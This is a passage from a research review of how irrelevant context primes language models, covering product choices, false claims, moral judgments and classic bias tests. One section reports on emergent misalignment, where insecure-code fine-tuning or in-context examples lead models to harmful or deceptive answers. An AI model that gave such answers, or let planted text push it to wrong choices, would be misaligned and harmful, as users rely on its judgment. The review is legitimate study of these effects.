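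The sentence's effect is also unclear from the table. After a related word in a sentence, GPT-3 was about as confident as it was after any word on its own. The large gap between related and unrelated words in sentences may therefore come mostly from unrelated words lowering its confidence. Testing this would require a baseline with no prime.

Colombi and Strapparava (2025), in *Semantic Priming in GPT*, tested GPT-4o mini on sentences with a missing word, such as "The Ferrari finished six places … the Mercedes". The target word here was "above", and the word placed before the sentence (the prime) was either related, "below", or unrelated, "postage". They planned to compare the target's probability after each prime for 250 targets. But the model returned only its 15 most likely alternatives at each step, and in 40% of the 500 trials they could not recover the target from these. For the 127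 targets with both probabilities, the target was significantly more probable after the related prime. When the researchers filled in the missing values with statistical estimates, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.088).

Targets are often missing because they were improbable, and neither analysis handles this well. If "above" appears on the list after "below" but not after "postage", that is a sign of priming. Yet the first analysis discards the pair, and the second replaces the missing value with an estimate from the values that were found. It would be better to treat a missing target as less likely than the last word on the list. The experiment suggests that GPT-4o mini is subject to semantic priming, but it doesn't show how strongly.

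### Themes and a judge model

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, tested whether a whole theme carries over after a change of subject. Their benchmark has 300 items, of which 100 concern priming. One of these begins with a vivid paragraph about a volcanic eruption, moves on to a dry technical note on colour settings for printing, and ends with a request for three codenames for a data compression library. The control conversation replaces the eruption paragraph with a neutral one of about the same length, which describes the Dewey Decimal system for classifying library books.

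GPT-4o-mini then compared the two sets of codenames and scored the theme's influence from 0 to 100. The instructions capped the score at 20 if the names contained no word or close paraphrase from the priming text, and at 40 if they matched fewer than two aspects of the theme, such as its setting and mood. The 17 models' average scores ranged from 43 for Llama 3.3 70B to 52 for o4-mini-high, near the scoring guide's border between moderate and strong influence.

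These scores are hard to trust because the prompt told the judge what the theme was and which answer came after it. Given a volcano theme, the judge may count a name like "Magma" or, less convincingly, "Core" as a sign of influence. Qin and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the models' overall ranking hardly changed. But if the second judge had the same information, it could have made the same mistake. Giving the judge two control answers, one falsely labeled as following the volcano, would have shown what score it gives when there is no influence. Holtzman and West's guesser avoids the problem because it isn't told which story goes with the word and has a known chance level.

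The benchmark counts a strong influence as a success, a sign that the model adapts to its surroundings without being told to, but it is a failure for someone who wants a codename unrelated to an earlier topic. Qin and colleagues found that models with higher priming scores also broke the task's other rules more often, with a correlation of 0.63.

### Wrong answers that follow a pattern

An unrelated sentence can change answers to factual questions as well as to open ones, such as those about codenames and favourite foods. In *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), Cheng, Cao and colleagues had models complete sentences such as "The original language of A Secret was". Llama-3 8B answered "French", but when the sentence "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" came first, it answered "Japanese". For another work, a sentence about an opera composer led to the answer "Italian", and one about a Toyota led to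 "Japanese".

The researchers paired each of 27,600 questions with 3,900 unrelated statements, making about 106 million prompts. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 47% to 43% for Llama-3 and from 38% to 35% for Mistral 7B. But the answer changed in 38% of cases for Llama-3 and 48% for Mistral. Most of these changes don't show up in the accuracy figures because the models were wrong more than half the time to begin with, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect the score. In about a quarter of Llama-3's cases, the new answer had not been among its ten most likely answers without the added statement.

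Cheng and colleagues think the model combines the kind of answer the question calls for, such as a language, with a feature of the unrelated sentence, such as Honda's home country. To check this, they examined 500 of the candidate answers that the unrelated sentence had brought into the top three. Of these, 71% were of the right kind and had an identifiable link to the sentence. Llama-3 70B was affected about as often as the 8B model.

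None of these models had instruction training, and the prompts gave them text to continue rather than a question to answer. A chat assistant may be better at recognising that the Honda is irrelevant. The tests also had no neutral sentence for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how many of the changes came simply from adding text, although that alone would not explain why mentioning a Japanese car leads to "Japanese".

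### Numbers with associations

In the last section numbers acted through their size. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, used them for what they bring to mind. The prompt contained five examples in which the instruction "Think about a number" was followed by a number, and then asked the model to pick 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Abram compared ten conditions, with 100 runs of each:

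- no examples at all
- random numbers
- made-up words in place of numbers
- memorable numbers, such as 42
- lucky or sacred numbers
- mildly taboo numbers
- numbers linked to emergencies and crime
- numbers that extremist groups use as codes
- numbers from science fiction and other literature
- a mixture of several kinds

A program picked out the guests' names and sorted them into categories. Abram counted some of these categories as dark, such as villains, conquerors and dictators. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, chose mostly the same guests in every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more dark figures after examples of any kind, even lucky numbers, than after no examples. After the extremist codes, a few of its lists contained only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three, shifted the same way, but only a half to a quarter as much, and never produced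 such a list.

In about 40% of the runs with made-up words, Sonnet replied with more nonsense instead of addressing the dinner party. Abram concludes that models imitate the format of the examples and, through a separate mechanism, pick up associations from their content. The claim about associations is well supported, because the sets of numbers share a format and still led to different guests. The claim about format is less so. The examples showed nonsense as the answer to a simple request, so a model that replied with nonsense was copying the content of the answers as well as their format.

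The dark guests are also limited evidence because the experiment used one task and three models from one company, and the sorting relied on Abram's own list of names. The list counts Napoleon and Marie Antoinette as "dark-adjacent", and it includes the phrase "queen of France" under both a benign and a dark category. The count can also misrepresent a reply. In one run, Sonnet named a table full of Nazis, then identified the numbers as hate symbols and refused to go on, but the program still recorded the guests.

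Abram argues that Haiku is immune because it lacks the cultural associations that connect the numbers with dark figures. Asking Haiku what the numbers stand for would be an easy way to check. The results don't show that the effect consistently grows with ability, since Opus's answers changed less than Sonnet's.

The prompt also presents the numbers as answers the assistant has already given. An assistant that gives one extremist code after another sounds like an extremist, so a model that continues the text in character would invite guests an extremist would choose. That would still be a bad answer, but it would come from an inference about who is speaking, which is more than word association. Putting the same numbers in a user's message would help separate the two explanations.

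### Can examples make a model misbehave more broadly?

Abram took the dinner-party question from work by Betley and colleagues (2025) on emergent misalignment. They found that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on code with security flaws can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. They also tried putting the examples in the context without any training. According to Abram, they saw no misalignment in GPT-4o even with 256 examples. Afonin and colleagues (2025) later reported that examples in the context were enough to cause misalignment.

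The dinner-party results are compatible with Betley and colleagues' null result, although Abram presents them as contrary to it. Betley and colleagues used insecure code, an older model and a test for harmful behaviour, while Abram used numbers, newer models and a count of unpleasant guests. Inviting guests such as Napoleon is not itself a form of misalignment. Abram suggests that GPT-4o may not have been capable enough to show the effect, but did not test GPT-4o or use any code, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. Afonin and colleagues' result conflicts with the null result more directly, because it concerns misalignment itself. To resolve the conflict, researchers would need to test both sets of models with the same examples and questions.

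One plausible reason for the disagreement is the form of the examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on harmful material such as bad medical advice, and then on the same material rewritten as code. Changes of format like this cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Models also misbehaved more on questions whose internal representations were close to those of the training material. If examples in the context work the same way, insecure code would be a poor choice for shifting answers to everyday questions. But Li and colleagues found no such pattern when they prompted a model to act as an evil character instead of training it, so the fine-tuning results may not apply to examples in the context.

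## Can irrelevant reading change a model's decisions and judgments?

A passage about other people's affairs can change what a model decides, even when nobody asks the model to act on it. Zheng and colleagues, who devised the greeting-card and charger tasks, found average shifts of about 25 percentage points in each direction on everyday workplace choices. Neither option in those choices is correct, so a shift shows that the model's preference is unstable but not that its answer is wrong. The researchers therefore ran three further tests:

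- 15 choices about housing, energy and working arrangements, each after a real Reddit comment
- 24 purchases in which a stated rule determines the right product
- 18 statements about wind energy, half of them false, which the model had to accept or reject

### Twenty-four workplace choices

The greeting-card task is one of 24 choices between a more cautious and a less cautious action. Another is whether to have a text proofread a second time or publish it after one check. For each choice, GPT-5.6 wrote two bulletins of 250 to 350 words about other organisations, one describing defects, delays or shortages and the other work that went well. GPT-5.6 was told not to include commands, recommendations or any link to the reader's own decision.

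The model under test received the bulletin in one message, introduced with "Read the following external document", and the task in the next, without replying in between. The baseline left out only the first message. The researchers used six versions of the prompt, which differed in how the options were labelled and in whether and where they included an instruction to answer only with a letter. They ran each version with both orders of the options and sampled each resulting prompt ten times, which gave 120 answers per task in each condition.

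The table shows how often each model chose the less cautious action with no bulletin, and how many percentage points that rate shifted after each kind of bulletin. The first five models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Baseline | After failures | After successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.9% | −0.1 | +19.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.7% | −5.0 | +24.2 |
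| Qwen3-32B | 41.6% | −14.9 | +24.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.2% | −31.4 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9% | −19.1 | +26.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | −49.9 | +17.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7% | −36.0 | +36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8% | −40.1 | +42.0 |
| Average | 43.4% | −24.6 | +25.3 |

All eight models usually chose the cautious action after reading about failures and the less cautious one after reading about successes. Claude Opus 4.7 took the less cautious action in under 1% of cases after the failures and in 83% after the successes. The shifts are uncertain for Gemma and Mistral after failures and for Qwen3-30B-A3B after successes, because their confidence intervals include zero.

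The three closed models, which are available only through their companies' own services, shifted more on average (42 points after failures and 32 after successes) than the open-weight ones (14 and 22). But Zheng and colleagues ran the closed models with reasoning off and limited them to very short answers in a fixed format. Many people use these models with reasoning on. The researchers tested only one model, Qwen3-32B, both with and without reasoning, and its shifts did not shrink with reasoning.

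The size of the shift also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Among the open-weight models, the average shift after failures was 8 points when the prompt used plain letters as labels and gave no instruction about the form of the answer, and 24 points when the question ended with "Answer only with (A) or (B)". The 25-point averages are therefore specific to the prompts used, and other prompts could give a much larger or smaller figure.

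### Could the caution be reasonable?

As in the greeting-card case, reports of failures elsewhere give the model a weak reason to be cautious. Being told to read the document is also a reason to think it matters, so some shift in the model's answers may be reasonable.

The size of a shift also doesn't show whether the model gave the report too much weight. If the two actions are almost equally good, a slight reason is enough to decide between them, and a consistent adviser who accepts that reason would choose the same action every time. The rate at which the adviser chooses the other action could then fall from 50% to 0%, even if the adviser gives the report no more weight than it deserves.

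This probably doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. The confidence interval around its 50-point fall is 34 to 65 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 39 points between tasks. The model ended near zero on practically every task, so its starting rates must have varied about as much. It therefore clearly preferred one action on many of the tasks at the start, and the bulletin reversed that preference wherever it had favoured the less cautious action. That looks like an overreaction to reports about unrelated firms.

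Comparing models with people would help show how much of the shift is excessive, but Zheng and colleagues had no human participants. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* makes this comparison for other weak cues, such as default options, recommendations and highlighted information. Cues that slightly shifted people's choices shifted the models' choices much more, sometimes towards better payoffs and sometimes towards worse. Unlike the insurer's summary, these cues were part of the choice itself, so the result only indirectly supports the suspicion that models overreact.

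The Reddit comments give the model less reason to change its answer. In one task, a fictional person who expects to stay in the same community can buy a home or keep renting. The writer of one comment likes fixing things and hates renting, while the writer of another loves not being responsible for repairs. Neither comment contains any facts about the fictional person. Swapping a comment for its opposite changed the five open-weight models' probability of choosing an option by an average of 56 percentage points on housing and 40 on energy, compared with the 28 points on working from home.

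Neutral text about housing or energy had little effect on answers about those topics, so the gaps there come mainly from the opinions. Compared with neutral text, a comment in favour of renting raised the probability of renting by 32 points, and one in favour of buying raised the probability of buying by 23. Comments in favour of nuclear power and wind raised the probability of those choices by 27 and 13 points, respectively. All four confidence intervals exclude zero. These shifts aren't clearly errors, though, because someone who is undecided about renting might reasonably learn something from other people's experience of it.

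### A purchase with one right answer

The product test is decisive because the user states the rule for choosing. The model must pick the cheapest product that meets every listed requirement, and the prompt describes the listed specifications as authoritative. There are 24 tasks, each with two candidates, covering eight kinds of product. The wrong product is cheaper but fails a requirement in half of the tasks, like the 60-watt charger, and meets the requirements but costs more in the rest.

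GPT-5.6 wrote short reviews of each product's packaging, appearance, labels or customer service without access to the prices or specifications. The researchers checked by hand that no review changed these details or reported a malfunction. A reader who applies the rule should therefore choose the same product with or without the reviews.

With no reviews, the five open-weight models gave the wrong product an average probability of 9.1%. The table shows how three reviews of one product changed that probability.

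| Reviews before the question | Change in the probability of the wrong product, in points |
|---|---|
| Praise for the right product | +0.2 |
| Criticism of the right product | +2.4 |
| Praise for the wrong product | +19.2 |
| Criticism of the wrong product | +17.1 |

Zheng and colleagues' main result averages two conditions that ought to favour the wrong product: criticism of the right product and praise for the wrong one. Across the two, the probability of the wrong product rose from 9.1% to 19.9%. Criticism of the right product had little effect, so most of the increase came from praise for the wrong one, which alone roughly tripled its probability, to about 28%. Criticising the wrong product raised its probability almost as much as praising it.

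Which product the reviews discussed therefore mattered far more than what they said about it. Switching the reviews from the right product to the wrong one shifted the probability by 16.9 points, while changing criticism to praise increased the reviewed product's probability by only 2.2 points. Complaints about the 60-watt charger's box would make these models almost as likely to choose it as compliments would.

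Extra text alone can't explain this result, because reviews of the right product added a similar amount of text and caused few errors. Mentioning a product doesn't seem to fully explain it either. If a mention made a product more attractive, reviews of the right product should have reduced the 9.1% error rate, but on average they did not.

The reviews also raised the probability of choosing the wrong product more when that product failed a requirement than when it was only more expensive. In the main comparison, the increases were 13.5 and 8.1 points, respectively.

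The effect varied widely between models. Praise for the wrong product raised its probability by 30 points for Mistral, 26 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 19 for Gemma, but only 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's workplace choices had shifted by 19 and 26 points, so a model whose preferences change easily can still apply a clear rule fairly reliably. Zheng and colleagues did not give the closed models this test, and we can't predict how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 would do on it from their large shifts on workplace choices.

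The five models also had to answer immediately, without first writing out a check of each requirement. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the answer. Even after praise for the wrong product, the models gave the right one an average probability of about 72%, so someone who always took the more probable answer might see fewer mistakes than these figures suggest. The test shows that irrelevant reviews can push a model towards a wrong answer, but it doesn't measure how often a current assistant would buy the wrong charger.

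### Accepting false claims

The wind-energy statements also have a correct answer, but the model has to rely on what it learned in training, because the prompt contains no facts about turbines. The statements come in nine pairs, each with one false and one true statement. In one pair, the false statement is that the oil in a wind turbine's gearbox has to be changed every 500 hours, and the true one is that turbines with gearboxes need lubricating oil. Each pair followed one of its own eight passages about everyday activities outside wind energy, making 72 passages in all.

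The passages raised the five open-weight models' average probability of accepting a false statement from 13.7% to 28.2%. Acceptance rose in all five models and for all nine false statements, and the average rise per statement ranged from about 4 to 27 points. Acceptance of the true statements barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.8%. The passages therefore raised acceptance of false statements by 14.2 points more than acceptance of true ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 23 points.

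The true statements test whether a passage simply makes a model more inclined to answer "Accept". Their acceptance rate was already close to 90%, so it had less room to rise. A rough calculation with odds allows for this. The rise from 13.7% to 28.2% multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.5. The same factor would have raised acceptance of the true statements to about 95%, a gain of 6.4 points. The actual gain was 0.2 points, and the upper limit of its confidence interval was 5.5 points. A general inclination to accept therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could account for part of the 14.2-point difference.

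Zheng and colleagues interpret the result as an effect of material that neither states nor supports the false claim. That is literally true of the one passage they print in full, but the passage is a close analogy. It describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox oil needed frequent, scheduled replacement in full during normal operation. A reader who knew little about turbines might infer that their gearboxes are similar. The story gives much less support to the true counterpart, that turbines need oil at all. The asymmetry between true and false statements may therefore arise because the passages resemble the false ones, rather than because models are especially susceptible to falsehoods.

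A passage about a sawmill is still poor evidence about wind turbine maintenance, and the models mostly rejected the claim before they read the passage. The test would be more informative with a third set of passages on similar subjects that don't mirror the claim, such as an account of how the sawmill trains its staff. As it stands, the test shows that a misleading analogy can make a model doubt what it knows. The purchases are better evidence that irrelevant material has an effect, because nothing in the reviews resembles a fact that would justify the wrong choice.

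### Stories before moral judgments

Some moral choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, also have a fairly clear right answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unrelated experience can change a model's answer to such questions. They drew on psychological experiments in which a pleasant smell in a shopping mall made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so.

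Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short stories and 30 images. Ten of each were pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. The stories are mild. In a pleasant one, "you" read the newspaper over breakfast; in a neutral one, you brush your hair after a party; in an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a station. The word "Later" separates each story from the moral question. They paired every story with every question, reversed the order of the options in half the runs, and measured the probability of choosing the action that follows a common moral rule.

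These are the average probabilities for 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better:

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Its probability of choosing the moral action dropped by about 30 points after an unpleasant story and by 20 after a neutral one, so only about 9 points can come from the unpleasantness. The content mattered more for Qwen3 4B, with a gap of nearly 13 points between unpleasant and neutral stories. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, moved by about one point.

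Two other tests asked the models to judge other people's behaviour. On 500 questions of the form "Is this action wrong?", unpleasant stories raised Qwen3 4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" from 12% to 33%, while neutral stories raised it to 17%. Unpleasant stories raised Gemma's probability from 33% to 50%, while neutral ones hardly changed it. GPT-4.1, however, judged most harshly after the neutral stories.

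The last test used 250 real quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. With no story, Qwen3 4B gave a 47% probability to the verdict that the writer was not at fault. This rose to 73% after neutral stories, such as a description of someone brushing their hair, and to 79% after unpleasant ones. The 26-point rise from adding a neutral story was much larger than the 6-point difference between neutral and unpleasant stories. The unpleasant stories made Qwen more lenient towards the writers, although they had made it harsher on the shorter questions.

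In the second and third tests, the story was in the system prompt, the opening instructions that usually set an assistant's role. The same text then asked "you" to evaluate a scenario or, in the third test only, described "you" as a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas. The prompt in the first test also said that "you" had an unpleasant encounter, then asked what you would do. A model could treat these prompts as the start of a character's day and predict what the character would do next. One written-out chain of reasoning from Qwen3 4B included the suggestion that the user might be in a bad mood because of an untidy roommate. A bad mood can help predict what someone will do, but it doesn't affect which action is right, so an answer influenced by it is still a moral mistake if the user wanted advice.

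Images shifted answers less than stories did. The largest difference between unpleasant and neutral images was about 1.6 points, for Gemma on the more ambiguous dilemmas. The researchers tested images on only two small models, so it is hard to tell whether images generally shift answers less than text does.

### How much do relevant facts change moral judgments?

Moral judgments should change when the morally relevant facts change, and Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied such changes in 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took dilemmas from the collection that Shaw and colleagues used, such as whether to kill a gang leader when that is the only way to save hostages, and rewrote each in up to three ways. One version spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and a third replaced strangers with people close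 to the person deciding, such as family.

The final set has 302 dilemmas and 585 rewritten versions. Every model answered each of them 60 times, across three wordings of the question and both orders of the options. Nearly all the models chose to break the rule more often in the rewritten versions, in most cases by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that usually followed the rules in the original dilemmas shifted by about as much as models that did so less often, so a model's answers to the original dilemmas are a poor guide to how much further details will change its answers.

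Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma, so their answer couldn't be influenced by having answered another version. People's answers shifted most when the text made the victims close to them (12 points), less when it described suffering vividly (10.5), and least when it spelled out the benefits (8). The benefits had the largest effect on most models. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as people. The survey is small, and its 20 dilemmas give only a rough idea of how closely the models' shifts match people's.

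A family tie or a larger benefit could be a reason to decide differently, so these figures don't measure the influence of irrelevant text. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes. Their results are still a useful comparison for Shaw and colleagues' distractors. On the ambiguous dilemmas, where both actions break some rule, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the rule-following action by 1 to 5.5 points compared with neutral ones. Relevant details had a larger effect than unpleasant stories on similar dilemmas, as they should. The comparison is only rough, because the two teams mostly tested different models and measured choices differently.

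### Distressing stories and "anxiety"

Some researchers have used emotional text to put a model in something like a mood before it makes a decision. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 prompts meant to induce anxiety. The model explored more in a decision task, trying out options rather than keeping to the one that had given the highest rewards. It also gave more biased answers on a test of prejudices such as racism and ageism than after happy prompts. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, so this result may not hold for current ones.

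Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) later measured the supposed mood itself in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. They had GPT-4 read traumatic narratives and then answer an anxiety questionnaire. The narratives raised its anxiety score, and mindfulness exercises then lowered it, but not back to the baseline. "Anxiety" is a metaphor here, and the researchers do not suggest that the model feels anything.

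The questionnaire is also a weak test of priming because it is related to the narrative. A description of a traumatic event followed by a question about the narrator's feelings would normally continue with an account of distress, so a model that gives one may only be keeping the story consistent. To show that the narrative has wider effects, researchers need to ask about an unrelated subject.

Shopping is one such subject. *Inducing state anxiety in LLM agents reproduces human-like biases in consumer decision-making* (Ben-Zion, Elyoseph and others, 2026), cited by Zheng and colleagues, describes an experiment that put distressing narratives before shopping choices. Purchases are better evidence than questionnaires because a traumatic story doesn't imply any particular groceries. But people under stress do shop differently, so a model might again be predicting what the narrator would buy.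 A change in purchases is also an error only if the shopper has stated requirements, as in the charger task. A useful experiment would put a distressing narrative before a purchase with a fixed right answer.

### Pictures before a game

Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether pictures of kind or aggressive people change how a model treats the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each loses $1, and if both defect, each loses $3. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses $5. Each player therefore loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, but both lose less if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

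Ong generated 30 images of kind or helpful behaviour and 30 of selfish or aggressive behaviour, and had six models play 200 rounds with each image. The prompt always stated that there had been no earlier rounds, so every round was an opening move and the models never had to react to an opponent. The table shows how often they defected.

| Model | Kind images | Aggressive images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% |
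| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 79.4% | 79.5% |

Five of the models defected significantly more often after the aggressive images, but the differences were only about 1 to 10 percentage points. Ong reports a "large" standardised effect for GPT-4o, which defected in 1.6% of rounds instead of 0.3%. A standardised effect is the difference divided by the typical variation, and GPT-4o's answers varied so little from image to image that even a tiny difference counts as large. Models that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected had little room to shift in one direction, so the images may have influenced them more than their answers show.

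As in Shaw and colleagues' study, adding any material at all could matter more than its content. Pixtral 12B defected in 37% of rounds with no image and in 63% after images of kindness. Ong suggests that images may distract some models regardless of what they depict. The experiment had no neutral images, such as pictures of furniture, to test this.

In a second experiment, the payoffs appeared in a coloured table. One version shaded mutual cooperation green and mutual defection red, and the other swapped the colours. Gemini 2.0 Flash defected in 38% of rounds when cooperation was green and in 96% when defection was green, a shift of 58 percentage points. GPT-4o shifted by 7 points and Pixtral by 9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama showed no significant change. Gemini had been among the less susceptible models in the first experiment, so resistance to one kind of prime is weak evidence of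 resistance to another. The colours didn't change the payoffs, which were printed in the same table, but green often marks a recommended option, and a model might take it as a hint from whoever made the table.

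## Which human bias experiments replicate in language models?

Some well-known human biases, such as anchoring and framing, appear in most language models researchers have tested. Results for many others depend on the model and the wording of the test. One recent study found several biases in the opposite direction from people's, though its scoring method may explain that.

### Turning a human experiment into prompts

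Psychologists often test for a bias by giving two groups of people versions of a question that differ in one detail. To test a model the same way, researchers write the two versions as separate prompts. The control prompt is neutral, and the treatment prompt contains the detail that should cause the bias.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, created 30,000 such tests, covering 30 biases. In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager allocating a budget to promote a new service on social media. The control prompt asks the model to choose an allocation from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. The treatment prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 87%. The table shows how the benchmark tests this bias and five others.

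| Bias | Tendency in people | Control prompt | Treatment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number seen earlier | Asks for an estimate | First asks whether it is above a given number |
| Framing | The same fact seems better in positive terms | Gives a figure in positive terms, such as a success rate | Gives the matching negative figure, such as the failure rate |
| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than an equal gain | Offers a sure gain or a gamble that could end in a loss | Offers the same options in the opposite order |
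| Availability | An event seems likelier when an example comes easily to mind | Asks how likely an outcome is | Adds a recent example of the outcome |
| Confirmation | People discount evidence against their past judgments | Lists arguments against a proposal the model has not yet decided on | Lists the same arguments after the model has decided |
| Escalation of commitment | People stick with a failing decision, especially their own | Says the model made a bad decision, and asks whether to change it | Says someone else made it |

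Only the anchoring and availability tests put a prime before an otherwise unchanged question. The framing test rewords the facts in the question, and the confirmation and escalation tests change what the model has supposedly done.

Some of these details could reasonably affect the answer. A recently missed deadline is some evidence that a supplier will miss the next one, so a higher estimate in the availability test is not necessarily a bias.

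The loss-aversion test has a flaw. The sure option is a gain of *a*, and the gamble gives an even chance of winning λ*a* or losing *a*. The gamble is worth *a*(λ − 1)/2 on average, which is more than *a* only if λ is above 3. The published design requires only that λ is above 2. For example, an even chance of winning $250 or losing $100 is worth $75 on average, so a model that takes a sure $100 instead is choosing the better option and showing no bias.

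### The first experiments on GPT models

In 2023, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 classic psychology vignettes (short hypothetical scenarios), and it made several human-like errors. Hagendorff and colleagues reported that year that intuitive errors found in earlier GPT models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) describes this change as an early sign that later training changes which biases a model shows.

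Shaki and colleagues tested GPT-3 for anchoring, priming, and three effects that psychologists usually find in people's response times. For those three, as for priming, they measured the model's confidence in the right answer instead.

The first was the distance effect, in which people compare two things faster when their sizes are further apart. GPT-3 was likewise more confident when it compared animals or numbers of very different sizes. The effect did not appear when GPT-3 put letters in alphabetical order, and it reversed with months, where GPT-3 was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones.

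The second effect, known as SNARC, is that people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right. GPT-3 instead had to answer with the word "left" or "right" depending on whether a number was above or below five. Its confidence was 91% when small numbers went with "left" and 74% when they went with "right". The same kind of link, including a version with "down" and "up", appeared in seven of the eight tests in which the size of the number mattered.

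The third was size congruity, where people are slower if the printed size of a word conflicts with the size of the thing it names. Shaki and colleagues used capital letters in place of large print. For one set of animals, GPT-3's confidence was 74% when the larger animal was in capitals and 67% when the smaller one was. For numbers, the result depended on the wording. Putting the larger number in capitals made GPT-3 less confident when the question used "less" and "greater" (82% against 88%), but more confident when it used "smaller" and "larger" (83% against 79%).

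### The large batteries

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers. GPT-4o filled in the researchers' templates to fit 200 management scenarios across 25 industries, and each model could reason about the options before choosing one. For most tests, the score is:

score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / (the larger of the two answers)

The value of k is set to 1 or −1 so that the score is positive when a model behaves like people. Across the 20 models, the average score was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion, but scores varied widely between models. Loss aversion was practically zero for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro but 0.73 for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B. Anchoring ranged from −0.05 to 0.67.

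On average, the models showed strong biases in the opposite direction from people in two tests. People tend to prefer things as they are (status-quo bias), and investors tend to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it (the disposition effect). The models preferred change in both tests.

Information bias, which is asking for information that could not affect the decision, had the highest average, 0.54. The control prompt asks how confident the model is in a plan, and the treatment prompt asks whether it needs more information. A careful adviser could be fairly confident in a plan and still want to know more, so this result is much weaker evidence of bias than the framing result.

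Malberg and colleagues also averaged the absolute values of the scores to measure how biased each model was overall. The models averaged between 0.32 and 0.41, while a program that picked options at random averaged 0.54. This measure counts inconsistent answers as bias, so it is a poor way to rank models. The signed scores do not have this problem, since the random program's signed scores averaged about zero.

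In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested more models on fewer biases. They collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models, using 220 scenario templates that they wrote with psychologists to cover eight biases. The share of answers that matched a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B.

There was no control prompt, so these percentages don't measure how much the context shifted the models' answers. Knipper and colleagues give the example of a friend's turbulent flight that ended in an emergency landing, followed by the question of whether flying or driving is safer. The answer "driving" counts as availability bias, even if the model would have said the same without the story. An answer unrelated to the options counts as unbiased, so a model that fails to answer can look resistant to bias. The results are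 better for comparing capable models with each other than for estimating how biased any of them is.

Even fairly capable models differed widely. On framing, 6% of o4-mini's answers matched the bias, compared with 84% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Most models did worse on representativeness, or judging by how well something fits a stereotype, such as assuming that the better-dressed of two people is the therapist and the other the electrician. GPT-4.1 gave the stereotyped answer 47% of the time.

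The amount of detail in the prompt also affected bias rates. Knipper and colleagues wrote each scenario at five levels of detail, some of which asked the model to be objective. From the first level to the fourth, the average rate of availability bias fell from 28% to 13%. But the tendency to explain behaviour by character rather than circumstances rose from 33% at the first level to 48% at the third. A model's measured bias rate therefore depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the prompts.

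### First impressions

The primacy effect is the tendency for early information to shape an impression more than later information. In Asch's 1946 experiment, people read two descriptions with the same adjectives, one listing the favourable words first and the other listing them last. They formed their impressions mainly from the words that came first.

In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) tested the same idea with 200 new pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three good and three bad traits, listed in a different order. For example, one was "humorous, strong, important, restrained, ungenerous, unreliable", and the other had the last three traits listed first.

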